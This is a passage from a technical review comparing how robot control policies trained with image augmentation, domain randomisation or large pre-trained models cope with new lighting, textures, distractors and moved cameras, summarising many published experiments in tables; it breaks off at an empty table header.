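Almuzairee and colleagues say that the output of a convolutional encoder cannot become invariant to rotations or shifts. They show that a trained encoder's output changes when the image is rotated, and that SVEA's actions vary more on geometrically altered images than on recoloured ones. In a two-dimensional map of the features from one task, the geometrically altered images also lie far from the clean ones. These results are good evidence that their encoders did not become invariant, but they don't prove that no encoder could.

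The claim does hold for an encoder that is made only of convolutions and produces useful features. Each output feature depends on only one patch of the image. If that patch is in the top left corner, turning the image by 180° replaces its contents with what was in the bottom right corner. The feature can keep its value for every possible image only if the patch's contents have no effect on it. Only features near the centre can be partial exceptions, because their patches overlap their original positions after the turn.

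An encoder whose final layer combines information from the whole image does not have this limit. For example, averaging each feature over all positions makes the output almost unaffected by shifts. But it also discards the locations of objects, which a policy controlling a robot arm needs.

In the last row of the table, the critic received only clean images, so the encoder never learned from strongly altered ones. The actor still scored 655 on rotations and shifts, close to the full method's 690. The encoder's features must therefore have contained enough information about a rotated scene, which the actor's own layers learned to use. On colours and videos, withholding altered images from the critic lowered the score by 226 points, so training the encoder on them seems far more important for appearance changes than for rotations and shifts.

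This matters mainly for methods that alter the critic's images but not the actor's. Imitation learning usually trains the encoder and action layers together on the same altered images, so it doesn't have SVEA's particular weakness.

### The missing comparison

SVEA was trained on both appearance and geometric changes, so its low score on rotations and shifts does not show that appearance training fails to transfer to geometric ones. Measuring transfer would require a policy trained only on recoloured and blended images and then tested on rotations and shifts.

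Almuzairee and colleagues trained separate policies on geometric and appearance changes, but tested each policy only on the kind of change it was trained on. Neither the main results nor the appendix reports how a policy trained on one kind performs on the other. Finding out would require no new training, since the same policies could be tested on the other half of the benchmark.

The detailed results allow a weaker check, namely whether adding the other family to the training mixture helped. The figures are averages over the six tasks and six tests in each family.

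| Method | Geometric tests, geometric training | Geometric tests, mixed training | Appearance tests, appearance training | Appearance tests, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ with all images altered | 456 | 217 | 642 | 246 |
| SVEA | 331 | 232 | 668 | 527 |
| SADA | 705 | 690 | 752 | 658 |

Mixed training scored lower in all six comparisons. If robustness carried over strongly between the two families, we might expect the extra variety to help at least once. But the mixture also halved the share of images from each family and made the learning problem harder, which could have hidden some transfer. Mintun and colleagues found that unrelated alterations reduced image classifiers' accuracy very little, so broad mixtures may harm reinforcement learning more than image classification.

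Training on the mixture may lower SADA's scores on geometric tests by more than the table shows. On two tasks, the spread of SADA's scores after purely geometric training suggests that one of the five runs failed completely, which would have reduced the score of 705.

Transfer can fail even between small and large versions of the same visual change. In a separate experiment with simulated robot arms, Almuzairee and colleagues tested policies on five tasks, such as opening a door, with strongly shifted images. DrQ, which had trained on shifts of a few pixels, succeeded in at most 3% of trials on any task. SADA, which had trained on large shifts, succeeded in 59 to 75%. Training on small random shifts is therefore poor preparation for a camera that may turn a long way.

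### From new colours to new lighting

Lighting should be tested separately because it can be harder to handle than a new background. In *KAGE-Bench* (2026), which makes one kind of visual change at a time, success fell by 87% with filters that alter the image's colours or brightness and by 81% with lighting effects. It fell by 53% with new backgrounds, 31% with distractors and 21% when the controlled character looked different. Training on more varied backgrounds reduced the loss from new backgrounds, but that is a benefit of direct training and doesn't show whether robustness carries over to lighting.

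Li, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, provide some of the clearest evidence of transfer from appearance training to lighting. They trained driving policies in a simulator under one weather condition and tested them in six others, which differed in rain, wetness and time of day. They compared a baseline, DrQ-v2 (a faster-learning successor to DrQ), with versions of SVEA built on DrQ-v2 and with their own technique, CNSN. The table gives the average reward per episode.

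| Method | Cloudy sunset (training) | Six other conditions | Heavy rain at noon (training) | Six other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 249 | 76 | 249 | 18 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 221 | 153 | 243 | 81 |
| SVEA with overlay | 173 | 109 | 204 | 61 |
| DrQ-v2 with CNSN | 225 | 230 | 225 | 206 |

Random convolution added 77 points in the new conditions after training at sunset and 63 after training in heavy rain, though it slightly lowered the reward in the training weather. These gains reflect transfer, since none of the policies had trained in the new conditions. We can't compute what share of the lost performance was recovered because Li and colleagues did not train a policy on varied weather. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to light, since rain adds streaks and reflections to the image and can change how the car handles.

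The gains varied a lot between conditions. After training at sunset, random convolution raised the reward from 36 to 169 in heavy rain at the same time of day, but only from 2 to 82 on a wet road at noon. Overlay did not help on the wet road at noon. After training in heavy rain at noon, overlay lowered the reward at cloudy sunset from 118 to 30. The average reward over several lighting conditions can therefore improve even when the training lowers the reward in one of them.

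CNSN alters the encoder's internal features instead of the pixels. Its main component, CrossNorm, takes a map X of one feature across the image and gives it the average and spread of the same feature in a random crop Y of another image:

X′ = σ(Y) · (X − μ(X)) / σ(X) + μ(Y),

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. Even dimming roughly multiplies a whole feature map by a constant, which changes μ and σ but leaves the pattern (X − μ)/σ intact. Swapping the averages and spreads therefore lets the policy practise for changes like dimming without ever receiving a dark image. A second component, SelfNorm, learns to adjust the average and spread of each map and stays active during testing.

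In the sunset experiment, CrossNorm alone raised the reward in new conditions from 76 to 183. SelfNorm alone gave 71, but the two together reached 230. These large gains suggest that much of the difficulty came from overall changes in brightness and contrast. CrossNorm does not imitate moving shadows. Li and colleagues did not test moved lamps separately from the rest of the weather, and they did not test a moved camera.

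*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also tested driving in new weather. SRM, which replaces random parts of the image's frequency content with noise during training, performed best. PIE-G, which uses an encoder pre-trained on ordinary photographs, did worse, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that those photographs had too much fine detail to prepare it for scenes such as a dark night. However, SRM coped badly with moving video backgrounds in robot-arm tasks.

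DrQ also seemed to generalise somewhat in the driving tests, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that it took much the same actions whatever the image showed. A policy that does not use the camera image is unaffected by any visual change, which is another reason to report a policy's score in the unchanged scene.

### From new colours to a moved camera

RL-ViGen lists appearance, lighting and camera view as separate categories. Most of its published scores combine appearance with lighting, but it tests camera view separately on three tasks with a simulated robot hand: opening a door, hammering a nail and turning a pen. Its appearance and lighting tests include the same three tasks, so readers can compare several methods side by side.

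PIE-G did best on these tasks when appearance and lighting changed. With small camera changes, PIE-G and another method, SGQN, did best. The other methods kept some of their ability, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small random shifts used in training. With large changes in the camera's position, direction and field of view, nearly every method except SGQN failed to generalise. The ranking on appearance and lighting therefore poorly predicted which method would generalise to large camera changes.

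SGQN is interesting because its training does not move anything in the image. It works out which pixels most affect the critic's estimate, hides the rest, and penalises any change in the estimate:

penalty = ( Q(image, action) − Q(image with other pixels hidden, action) )².

SGQN adds this to SVEA's training on altered images. Yuan and colleagues think the method makes the policy more sensitive to the shapes and relative positions of objects. If so, SGQN may choose actions using the gap between hand and object, which is the main exception to the geometric argument against transfer. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits SGQN's weaker results in driving and indoor navigation, where the camera faces outward from the vehicle or robot and no hand or body is in view.

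The example also shows that hiding the background is not always harmful when the camera moves, even though the background contains landmarks. Wang, Lian and Yu, in *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning*, remove the background more thoroughly. They train a separate network to pick out the moving foreground despite coloured boxes and changes in colour and brightness, and give the policy only what it picks out. On a simulated drawer task with new textures, this raised the reward by 61 to 229% over earlier methods. Their tests cover only new colours, textures and video backgrounds, so they do not show whether losing landmarks matters when the camera moves.

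*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, has the same gap between appearance and geometry. It works with policies that plan ahead by predicting how the encoder's features will change after each action. An unfamiliar image can introduce errors into the starting features, and these can grow with every predicted step. VIGOR applies overlay to half of the images in each training batch and trains the network to predict the features of the next, unblended images from both halves.

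The tests covered seven kinds of change, including light colour and camera position, on simulated control tasks and robot-arm tasks. The rewards are averages over all seven.

| Method | Control tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| TD-MPC2 (the planner that VIGOR builds on) | 599 | 40 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

These averages again combine the changes we want to separate. In additional tests, Park and colleagues found that rotated cameras "remain challenging", and they state that the method does not address geometric changes. This is the closest we have to a cross-family test, since VIGOR trained on overlay and small shifts but not on large rotations or new viewpoints. The result suggests that even strong appearance training leaves much of the camera problem unsolved, though it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

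Park and colleagues also describe VIGOR's robustness as "augmentation-agnostic", because it stayed strong when they replaced overlay with random convolution or with SRM's frequency noise. All three alterations leave objects where they are, so the experiment shows only that several kinds of appearance training can work. Overlay still did better than random convolution, and the amount of overlay also affected results. On two control tasks, applying overlay to every image instead of half of them cut the average reward from 823 to 516, or to 399 when the small shifts were also left out.

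Random convolution and similar training can substantially improve robustness to lighting changes, at least when the change is mostly in overall colour, brightness or contrast. Nobody has shown a comparable gain for camera pose in a test that isolates appearance training, and the results with large camera changes are mostly discouraging. A developer who expects the camera to roll or turn can add rotated and shifted images, provided that the actor trains on them too. SADA scored about 94 points lower on appearance tests with this broader mixture than with appearance training alone, so the mixture is worth using only if the camera is likely to move.

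## Training with crops, colour changes and varied demonstrations on robot arms

Xie and colleagues used imitation learning on a real robot to make the direct comparison that the reinforcement learning experiments lacked. They trained four copies of the policy, with colour changes, crops, both or neither, then tested them with new backgrounds, lighting, distractors, table textures and camera angles.

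### How hard each change was

The robot had to pick up a named item, such as a drinks can or a bag of crisps, from a countertop. The copy trained with both crops and colour changes gave these results in 24 or 36 trials for each kind of change.

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distractors | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
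| Turned camera | 45.8% |

The same patterned paper did little harm on the wall behind the counter but a lot on the counter itself. Two likely reasons are that the countertop surrounds the object in the image and that the training data contained many backgrounds but only three tables. Xie and colleagues also built *Factor World*, a simulated benchmark that can vary 11 properties of a scene. In simulation, new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distractors. The order was different on the real robot, which the team attributes to the variety of backgrounds in its training data.

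In simulation, new object textures were about as hard for the policies as new camera positions, and new table positions were about as hard as new table textures. The drop in success rate from moving the camera roughly doubled as the range of camera positions widened from 2.5 to 7.5 cm.

The robot started from a different place in each demonstration, but its head, which carries the camera, stayed at one angle throughout. Driving the base to a new place moves the camera and the arm together, so for the policy it amounts to moving the object. Turning the head changes where the camera points relative to the arm. None of the demonstrations covered that, which may explain the low result with a turned camera.

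### What crops and colour changes carried over to

Each crop was a 300 by 300 pixel window from a random place in the camera image, which shifts everything in the picture by the same amount. The colour changes were to brightness, contrast and saturation. Xie and colleagues also list hue changes, pixel noise and cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image.

On the real robot, crops helped most with turned cameras and new table textures, and also helped with distractors. Colour changes helped with new table textures. In simulation, colour changes helped mainly with textures on the object, table and background.

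Some of these gains come from training on changes that resemble the tested ones. A small turn of the head shifts most of the image by about the same amount, much as a crop does, and recolouring an image resembles changing a texture. Crops also helped with table textures, which is surprising, as Xie and colleagues note, because a crop leaves every colour and pattern unchanged. Under the geometric argument, training with moved cameras should not help with textures, so either that prediction is wrong or crops do more than imitate a moved camera.

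Colour changes brought no comparable benefit with turned cameras, which is consistent with the fact that they don't move objects within the image. Their benefit for table textures may not come from colour alone, because they included cutout, which resembles the covered patches that helped Ding and colleagues' robot with new tabletops.

### Why a crop might help with a new tabletop

Crops may simply make the training images more varied, making it harder for the network to memorise incidental details. If so, they should help under most kinds of visual change, and help less as demonstrations are added. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. When their simulator changed the background every frame instead of every episode, success on a real robot rose by 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the task. Changing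 the camera position every frame added 3 to 8 points.

Crops may also push the policy towards steering by the gap between gripper and object, since a crop leaves that gap unchanged. Such a policy would rely less on the edge of the table or marks on its surface. An experimenter could test this by shifting the whole image during a trial and checking whether the policy's actions stay the same.

Crops also cut strips off the edges of the image, which could stop the policy from depending on any one part of the counter. Blanking out the same strips without shifting the rest of the image would show whether the missing strips or the shift made the difference.

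During training, the software cropped each of the policy's six input images independently, which may also explain the benefit. Otherwise, a policy could find the moving arm by comparing successive images of a motionless table, which may fail when the table has an unfamiliar pattern. Independent crops shift the table's position from one image to the next, so the policy has to recognise objects within each image. If this explanation is right, using the same crop for all six images should remove the benefit.

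Chance could also explain the real-robot results. With 36 trials per copy and success rates near 50%, two equally good policies could easily differ by 20 points. Anyone repeating the experiment should train several networks for each kind of augmentation, as Xie and colleagues did in simulation.

Crops take almost no effort to add and helped with both kinds of change, so they are a sensible default for imitation learning as long as the object stays in the picture. They do not replace varied camera positions, because even the policy trained with crops failed more than half the time when the camera turned.

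### Demonstrations of other tasks in other places

Only 35% of the robot's demonstrations came from the setting used in the tests. The rest showed it doing other things elsewhere, such as opening a fridge or working a cereal dispenser. To find out whether these helped with picking up objects, Xie and colleagues trained three policies:

- one on the demonstrations from the test setting alone, about 40,000 of them;
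- one on the full dataset of more than 115,000;
- one on a random sample of the full dataset, as large as the first set.

The first two policies did about equally well with nothing changed, but the policy trained on the full dataset did better under every kind of change. Its advantage held even with a turned camera, although none of the extra demonstrations had a turned head either. However, it also had nearly three times as much training data, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

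The equally large random sample makes that separation possible because only about 14,000 of its demonstrations came from the test setting. The policy trained on it still did about as well as the first one under most changes. Demonstrations of other tasks therefore contributed roughly as much to robustness as demonstrations of the task itself.

New distractors were the main exception. The policy trained only in the test setting succeeded 75.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the one trained on the mixed sample. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Picking a named item from several may require practice at choosing between objects, which a task like opening a fridge doesn't provide. A team with old recordings of other tasks should include them, but should still collect demonstrations with clutter for any task that involves choosing an object.

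### Encoders trained on other images

An easier way to add variety is to use an encoder already trained on a large collection of images. Xie and colleagues tested two in simulation: CLIP, trained to match internet pictures with their captions, and R3M, trained on first-person videos of people handling objects. Policies using either encoder did well in the training scenes but succeeded much less often when the scene changed. CLIP was about as robust as a small network trained from scratch, but handled new object textures better. R3M generalised poorly to everything except new distractors.

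Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, compared 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks. They left each encoder unchanged ("frozen") and trained a small network on top of it with ten demonstrations per task. The demonstrations contained no visual changes, but the tests introduced new lighting, new textures, and one, three or nine distractors.

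R3M and VIP, another encoder designed for robot control, did very well in the training scenes. But under visual changes, the best of the four encoders designed for robots ranked seventh of the 15. Encoders trained on ImageNet photographs often did better, although R3M and VIP had learned from more images, and from images that look more like a robot's work. Success in the training scenes did not reliably predict success under visual changes. One encoder's success rate fell from 40% to 7% when the scene changed.

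The kind of augmentation used on the training photographs seemed to matter more than whether they had labels. Two of the stronger training methods, DINO and MoCo v3, recolour and blur the photographs as well as cropping them. If those alterations made the encoders more robust, the robustness carried over to changes in lighting and texture on a simulated table. But the encoders also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

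For the ten encoders that were vision transformers, the best predictor of robustness was how well they separate objects from their surroundings. These encoders assign each patch of an image a weight, called attention, which determines how much that patch contributes to the output. Burns and colleagues compared the high-attention area with the true outline of the object in ordinary photographs, using the Jaccard index:

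J = area in both / area in at least one.

An index of 1 means the two areas match exactly. Encoders with a higher index gave more robust policies and kept the highest success rates as distractors were added. Accuracy at labelling photographs and a tendency to recognise things by shape instead of texture were both poor predictors of robustness. Computing the index requires no robot trials, so a team could use it to shortlist encoders. However, the link between the index and robustness is a correlation among ten networks, so raising a particular encoder's index might not make its policy more robust.

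Burns and colleagues also tested two encoders on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver, changing both the screwdriver's position and the direction of the light. An encoder with a high index succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, and one designed for robot control succeeded in none. This agrees with the simulation results, but ten trials are too few to be conclusive. Because position and light changed together, it is also unclear which caused the failures.

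A good encoder can still lead to a fragile policy if the layers after it use the wrong features. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, addressed this by changing how the policy reads 14 frozen encoders. The usual approach summarises the whole image in one list of features, including the pattern of the tabletop. Their method keeps a separate list for each part of the image and learns which parts matter:

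summary = softmax( q · (F W_K)ᵀ / √d ) · F W_V.

Here F holds the local features, q is a learned query, W_K and W_V are learned weights, and d is the length of the query. The softmax turns the match between the query and each part into weights that add up to 1, so parts that match poorly contribute little.

The policies trained only on unchanged scenes, where the method raised average success from 63.1% to 66.4%. It helped much more with new tabletop textures and lights of different brightness, position and direction, tripling success on some tasks. A deeper policy network with as many adjustable weights did not perform as well, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the gain. CLIP was one of two encoders that did not benefit, perhaps because its training emphasises the picture as a whole.

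This is robustness to two kinds of visual change without training on either. It probably arises because a new tabletop and a new lamp both alter large areas of the image that are irrelevant to the task. Moving the camera also shifts the parts that matter, and neither Burns and colleagues nor Tsagkas and colleagues tested that. Future tests could also separate different kinds of lighting change. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) does this by dimming the lamps in one condition and adding a bulb that casts new shadows in another.

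### Leaving one family out of domain randomisation

Researchers can find out what each family contributes to domain randomisation by leaving out that family alone and training again. The less the success rate falls, the better the other families make up for the missing one.

In *Transferring End-to-End Visuomotor Control from Simulation to Real World*, James, Davison and Johns (2017) taught a robot arm to pick up a cube and drop it in a basket. They trained each policy on a million simulated images, then tested it in 32 trials on a real robot.

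| Simulated training | Reached the cube | Grasped it | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No distractors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain random colours instead of textures | 100% | 69% | 44% |
| No shadows | 81% | 46% | 19% |
| Camera fixed | 100% | 9% | 3% |
| Nothing varied | 72% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed-camera policy almost never completed the task, even though its training varied textures, colours, shadows and distractors. It always got within about 2 cm of the cube but rarely grasped it. The pinhole camera model predicts this error when the real camera is slightly offset from its simulated position.

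Textures did not make up for missing shadows in training either. After lifting the cube, the policy trained without shadows often lowered it again, possibly because it mistook the cube's shadow for the cube. The policy trained without distractors always succeeded on a clear table but never with distractors present, where the fully trained policy succeeded 75% of the time. Tobin and colleagues found the same weakness in their object detector.

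*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) supports the camera result with evidence from reinforcement learning. Fixing the viewpoint during training while varying textures and lighting severely reduced success on the real robot in every task except moving a block.

In *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023) added kinds of visual variation to training one after another. They trained policies in simulation for seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and straightening a rope, and ran each on a real arm 20 times. With only small shifts and colour changes applied to the rendered images, the arm never succeeded. Varying the textures of the robot, table, walls and floor raised average success to 56%. Adding varied lights and object colours raised it to 70%, and adding small camera movements raised it to about 90%.

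The order of additions matters in such a design, because if textures and lights protect against the same failures, whichever is added first will appear responsible for the improvement. Garcia and colleagues also measured each step on a simpler problem, locating three cubes in real photographs. Textures cut the average error from 7.6 to 2.5 cm. Adding varied lights then made no improvement, even on photographs that included dim and coloured light. This may be because textures had already provided the same robustness, or because varied lights have little effect in any order.

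They then tested the stacking policy under separate changes and compared it with a policy trained on 150 real demonstrations.

| Test, 20 trials each | Simulated training, everything varied | Real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 20 | 20 |
| Patterned tablecloth | 20 | 1 |
| Dim light | 19 | 17 |
| Coloured light | 16 | 14 |
| New cube colours | 18 | 19 |
| Moved camera | 11 | 8 |

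The policy trained on real demonstrations worked in dim light but almost always failed on a tablecloth, so robustness to one appearance change is weak evidence of robustness to another. The simulator-trained policy did worst when the camera was moved, even though its training included camera shifts of up to 10 cm and rotations of up to 3°.

Other robots depend more on lighting. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors, and they varied textures and lighting separately. Their figures are averages over three kinds of door.

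| Surfaces in training | Fixed lighting | Varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 12% | – |
| Plain random colours | – | 68% |
| 10% texture variation | 62% | 78% |
| Full texture variation | 69% | 84% |

Varying only the textures recovered most of the lost success, but the success rate was still 15 points lower than when the lighting varied too. A little texture variation with varied lighting also worked better than full texture variation without varied lighting. Varied textures can therefore replace some lighting variation, probably the part that changes overall colour and brightness, but it is still worth varying the lights.

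*VLK* (2026) tested a walking humanoid under lighting and camera changes together. Varying the lighting in training helped far more than varying the camera. Success was 41% with neither varied, 48% with only the camera varied, 87% with only the lighting varied and 90% with both. This looks like the reverse of what James and colleagues found, but the camera changes may have been mild, since they caused few failures once training included varied lighting. Walking also tolerates errors of a few centimetres that would ruin a grasp.

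Varying object pose in training seems at least as hard to replace with other kinds of variation. In *AffordSim* (2026), one policy's success rate at putting a banana on a plate fell from 50% to 10% when its training varied the background and lighting but not the banana's position. Each setting had ten trials, so the size of that drop is very uncertain.

### Varying one family at a time

Jin, Zhu and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, training each policy in simulation with only one family of visual changes. They then tested every policy on a real two-armed robot under several separate changes, which comes close to the full train-by-test table. The success rates below pool their five tasks, with 120 trials per policy in the unchanged real scene and 360 under each change.

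| Varied in training | Nothing changed | New tabletop | New lighting | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Backgrounds and tabletops | 23% | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Lighting | 22% | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| Distractors | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Camera position | 34% | 17% | 26% | 13% |
| Table height | 42% | 24% | 32% | 15% |

Transfer appears common, but some of it may reflect a policy that is simply better overall. Training in simulation with camera shifts of at most 1 cm led to more success under new lighting than training with varied lighting did. But it also nearly tripled success in the unchanged real scene, where the camera is never exactly where the simulator placed it.

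The share of its unchanged-scene success that each policy kept is more informative here than subtracting the gain in the unchanged scene, because a policy that starts at 12% can drop by at most 12 points. With nothing varied in training, the policy kept 48% of its success on a new tabletop. Training with varied lighting, distractors or camera positions left that share at 48 to 49%, while varying the table height raised it to 58% and varying backgrounds and tabletops raised it to 73%.

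Distractors show the same pattern. When they were added to the scene, the policy trained with no variation kept a third of its success, policies trained on any other family kept between 29% and 37%, and the policy trained on distractors kept 67%. The policy trained with no variation succeeded only 14 times in the unchanged scene, so its shares are rough, but the shares for policies trained on families other than distractors are close to one another. Under new lighting, the shares differ too little to interpret.

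Jin, Zhu and colleagues conclude that varying the geometry helps most in transferring a policy from simulation to a real robot, and their results support that. But most of the specific protection against changes in tabletop or distractors came from training on the same kind of change. They did not move the camera in their real-robot tests, so those tests can't show whether varying backgrounds or lighting would have protected against a moved camera.

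## What large pre-trained robot policies withstand

A policy trained on one robot's demonstrations encounters only the variety its developers included, while vision-language-action models learn from far more varied data. A typical one starts from a network trained on internet pictures and text, learns from demonstrations by many different robots, and is then fine-tuned on a smaller set for the robot it will control. OpenVLA, for example, learned from over 970,000 recorded movements. If that much variety covered every kind of visual change, developers would not need to train on each kind separately.

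In simulation, most of the best recent models cope with new lighting and backgrounds without special training. Moving the camera still causes many more failures, and results on real robots are less reassuring.

### Ten models and seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The models had learned the tasks from standard demonstrations. The tests changed one thing at a time, with about 2,000 episodes for each kind of change:

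- Camera: the scene camera moves up to twice as far away, swings 15° to 75° around the scene, or turns 2° to 10° on the spot.
- Lighting: the light changes in colour, direction, highlights or shadows.
- Background: the walls, floor or table get new textures.
- Sensor noise: the image is blurred, fogged or distorted as if by textured glass.
- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object moves.
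- Robot start: the arm begins in a different position.
- Instruction: the written instruction is reworded.

The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout | Robot start | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.1 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 37.2 | 81.5 |
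| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 43.7 | 73.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint training | 97.6 | 57.9 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 6.6 | 61.0 |
| π0-Fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 24.8 | 63.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 41.1 | 67.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 30.2 | 44.2 |
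| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 36.7 | 80.1 |

Averaged over the ten models, success was 91% with nothing changed, 68% with new backgrounds, 61% under new lighting and 28% with a moved camera. π0 succeeded 79.6% of the time under new lighting but only 15.8% with a moved camera. These averages don't show that camera changes are harder in general, because nobody matched the severity of the different kinds of change. Moving the camera 75° around the table gives a completely different image, although Fei and colleagues call their changes "modest".

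Broad pre-training doesn't explain which models did well. OpenVLA-OFT is fine-tuned from OpenVLA and shares its pre-training, yet it succeeded 86% of the time under new lighting, compared with 4% for OpenVLA. Fei and colleagues attribute the robustness of π0 and π0-Fast to their varied training. But when the camera was moved, π0-Fast succeeded about four times as often as π0, even though the two differ mainly in how they encode movements.

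### Why lighting and camera scores rise together

Models that succeed more often under new lighting also tend to succeed more often with a moved camera. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two success rates is about 0.79.

Some models are better at the tasks overall, which could explain this correlation even if robustness doesn't carry over. Success under new lighting correlates even more strongly with success when nothing has changed (rank correlation about 0.87). The ten models are also not independent, since five are OpenVLA or its descendants.

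The wrist camera is another common cause of success under both lighting changes and camera moves. Five of the models (two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, RIPT-VLA, π0 and π0-Fast) use one as well as the scene camera, and they have the highest success rates under both kinds of change, apart from a near-tie between π0 and one other model on camera moves. Among these five, the rank correlation between lighting and camera success is −0.4, so the positive correlation across all the models does not hold within this group, though five models are too few to establish a negative one.

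Fei and colleagues also compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had no wrist camera. Without the wrist camera, success with a moved camera fell from 59.7% to 16.8%, and success under new lighting fell from 85.8% to 68.2%. Success with new backgrounds stayed at about 92%. Adding a wrist camera can therefore raise success under both camera and lighting changes without any training on either.

The wrist camera helps when the scene camera moves because the test leaves the wrist view unchanged. This benefit appeared in all four of LIBERO's task groups. The effect under new lighting was less consistent. Removing the wrist camera cut success from 89% to 46% on the longest tasks but raised it from 74% to 86% on a group of object-handling tasks. The versions with and without the wrist camera came from separate training runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

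In a more extreme test, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black ones. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was black, but three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time when only the scene camera was black. Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist view protects against lighting changes because it stays relatively stable under them. The test shows that these models can often finish a task using the wrist view without the scene view, but not that the wrist images change less under new lighting. Showing that would require measuring how much the images change, or changing the light in one camera's images at a time.

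A policy that copes with a moved scene camera may simply be relying on its wrist camera, as Huang and colleagues' results also suggest. A fair test would therefore move each camera separately.

### Distractors and moved targets

The layout column combines extra objects with moved targets, and usually only a moved target changes what the robot should do. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, extra objects barely lowered the success of π0, π0-Fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, while moving the target lowered it much more.

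Tests with changed instructions also suggest that the models had partly memorised where the targets usually are. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the object-handling tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

A policy can therefore be robust to distractors because it reaches for a memorised place. It will ignore a new object beside the target, but it will also reach for the same place after the target has moved. Success with distractors is poor evidence that a policy can handle new object positions, and a test that changes both at once can hide the problem.

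### Fine-tuning on varied demonstrations

Fei and colleagues then fine-tuned the jointly trained version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied demonstrations. They tested it on the final version of their benchmark, which leaves out episodes that nearly every model solved, so the starting scores are mostly lower than in the first table.

| Change | Before | After | Gain in points | Varied in the fine-tuning data? |
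|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | 37.2 | Yes |
| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 10.7 | Yes |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 8.9 | Distractors only |
| Robot start | 21.7% | 30.3% | 8.6 | No |
| Instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 4.8 | Yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 2.9 | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 2.2 | Yes |

Fei and colleagues report robustness to "unseen environmental variations", but most of the kinds of variation they tested also appeared in training, with different settings. The training camera views, for instance, differed from the test views by 5°. The gains for camera, noise, instructions, backgrounds and lighting therefore reflect direct training rather than transfer from other kinds of variation.

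According to the appendix, Fei and colleagues produced the demonstrations by replaying recorded movements in altered scenes. This doesn't work when a change requires a different movement, so the data didn't include new robot starting states or moved targets. Automatically generated movements for new object poses were too unreliable to include.

Only the robot-start gain and part of the layout gain could therefore count as transfer. The size of that part is unknown, because the results after fine-tuning don't separate distractors from moved targets. The robot-start gain appeared in all four groups of tasks, so it is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps training on varied camera views taught the model to locate the gripper in the image instead of relying on a fixed position.

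But two other explanations are plausible. The fine-tuned model had 100,000 extra training steps, and no comparison model had the same amount of extra training on unchanged scenes. The starting model was also unusually weak on robot start. The ordinary OpenVLA-OFT, trained separately on each group of tasks, scored 31.9%, slightly more than the fine-tuned model's 30.3%.

### Tuning on one family only

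Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test transfer more directly in *VLA-Retain*. They tuned only the image-processing part of five models, on moved cameras alone or sensor noise alone, then tested every version on all seven families in LIBERO-Plus. The table shows changes in success in percentage points, where "elsewhere" is the average over the six families that the tuning did not cover.

| Model | Camera tuning: camera | Camera tuning: elsewhere | Noise tuning: noise | Noise tuning: elsewhere |
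|---|---|---|---|---|
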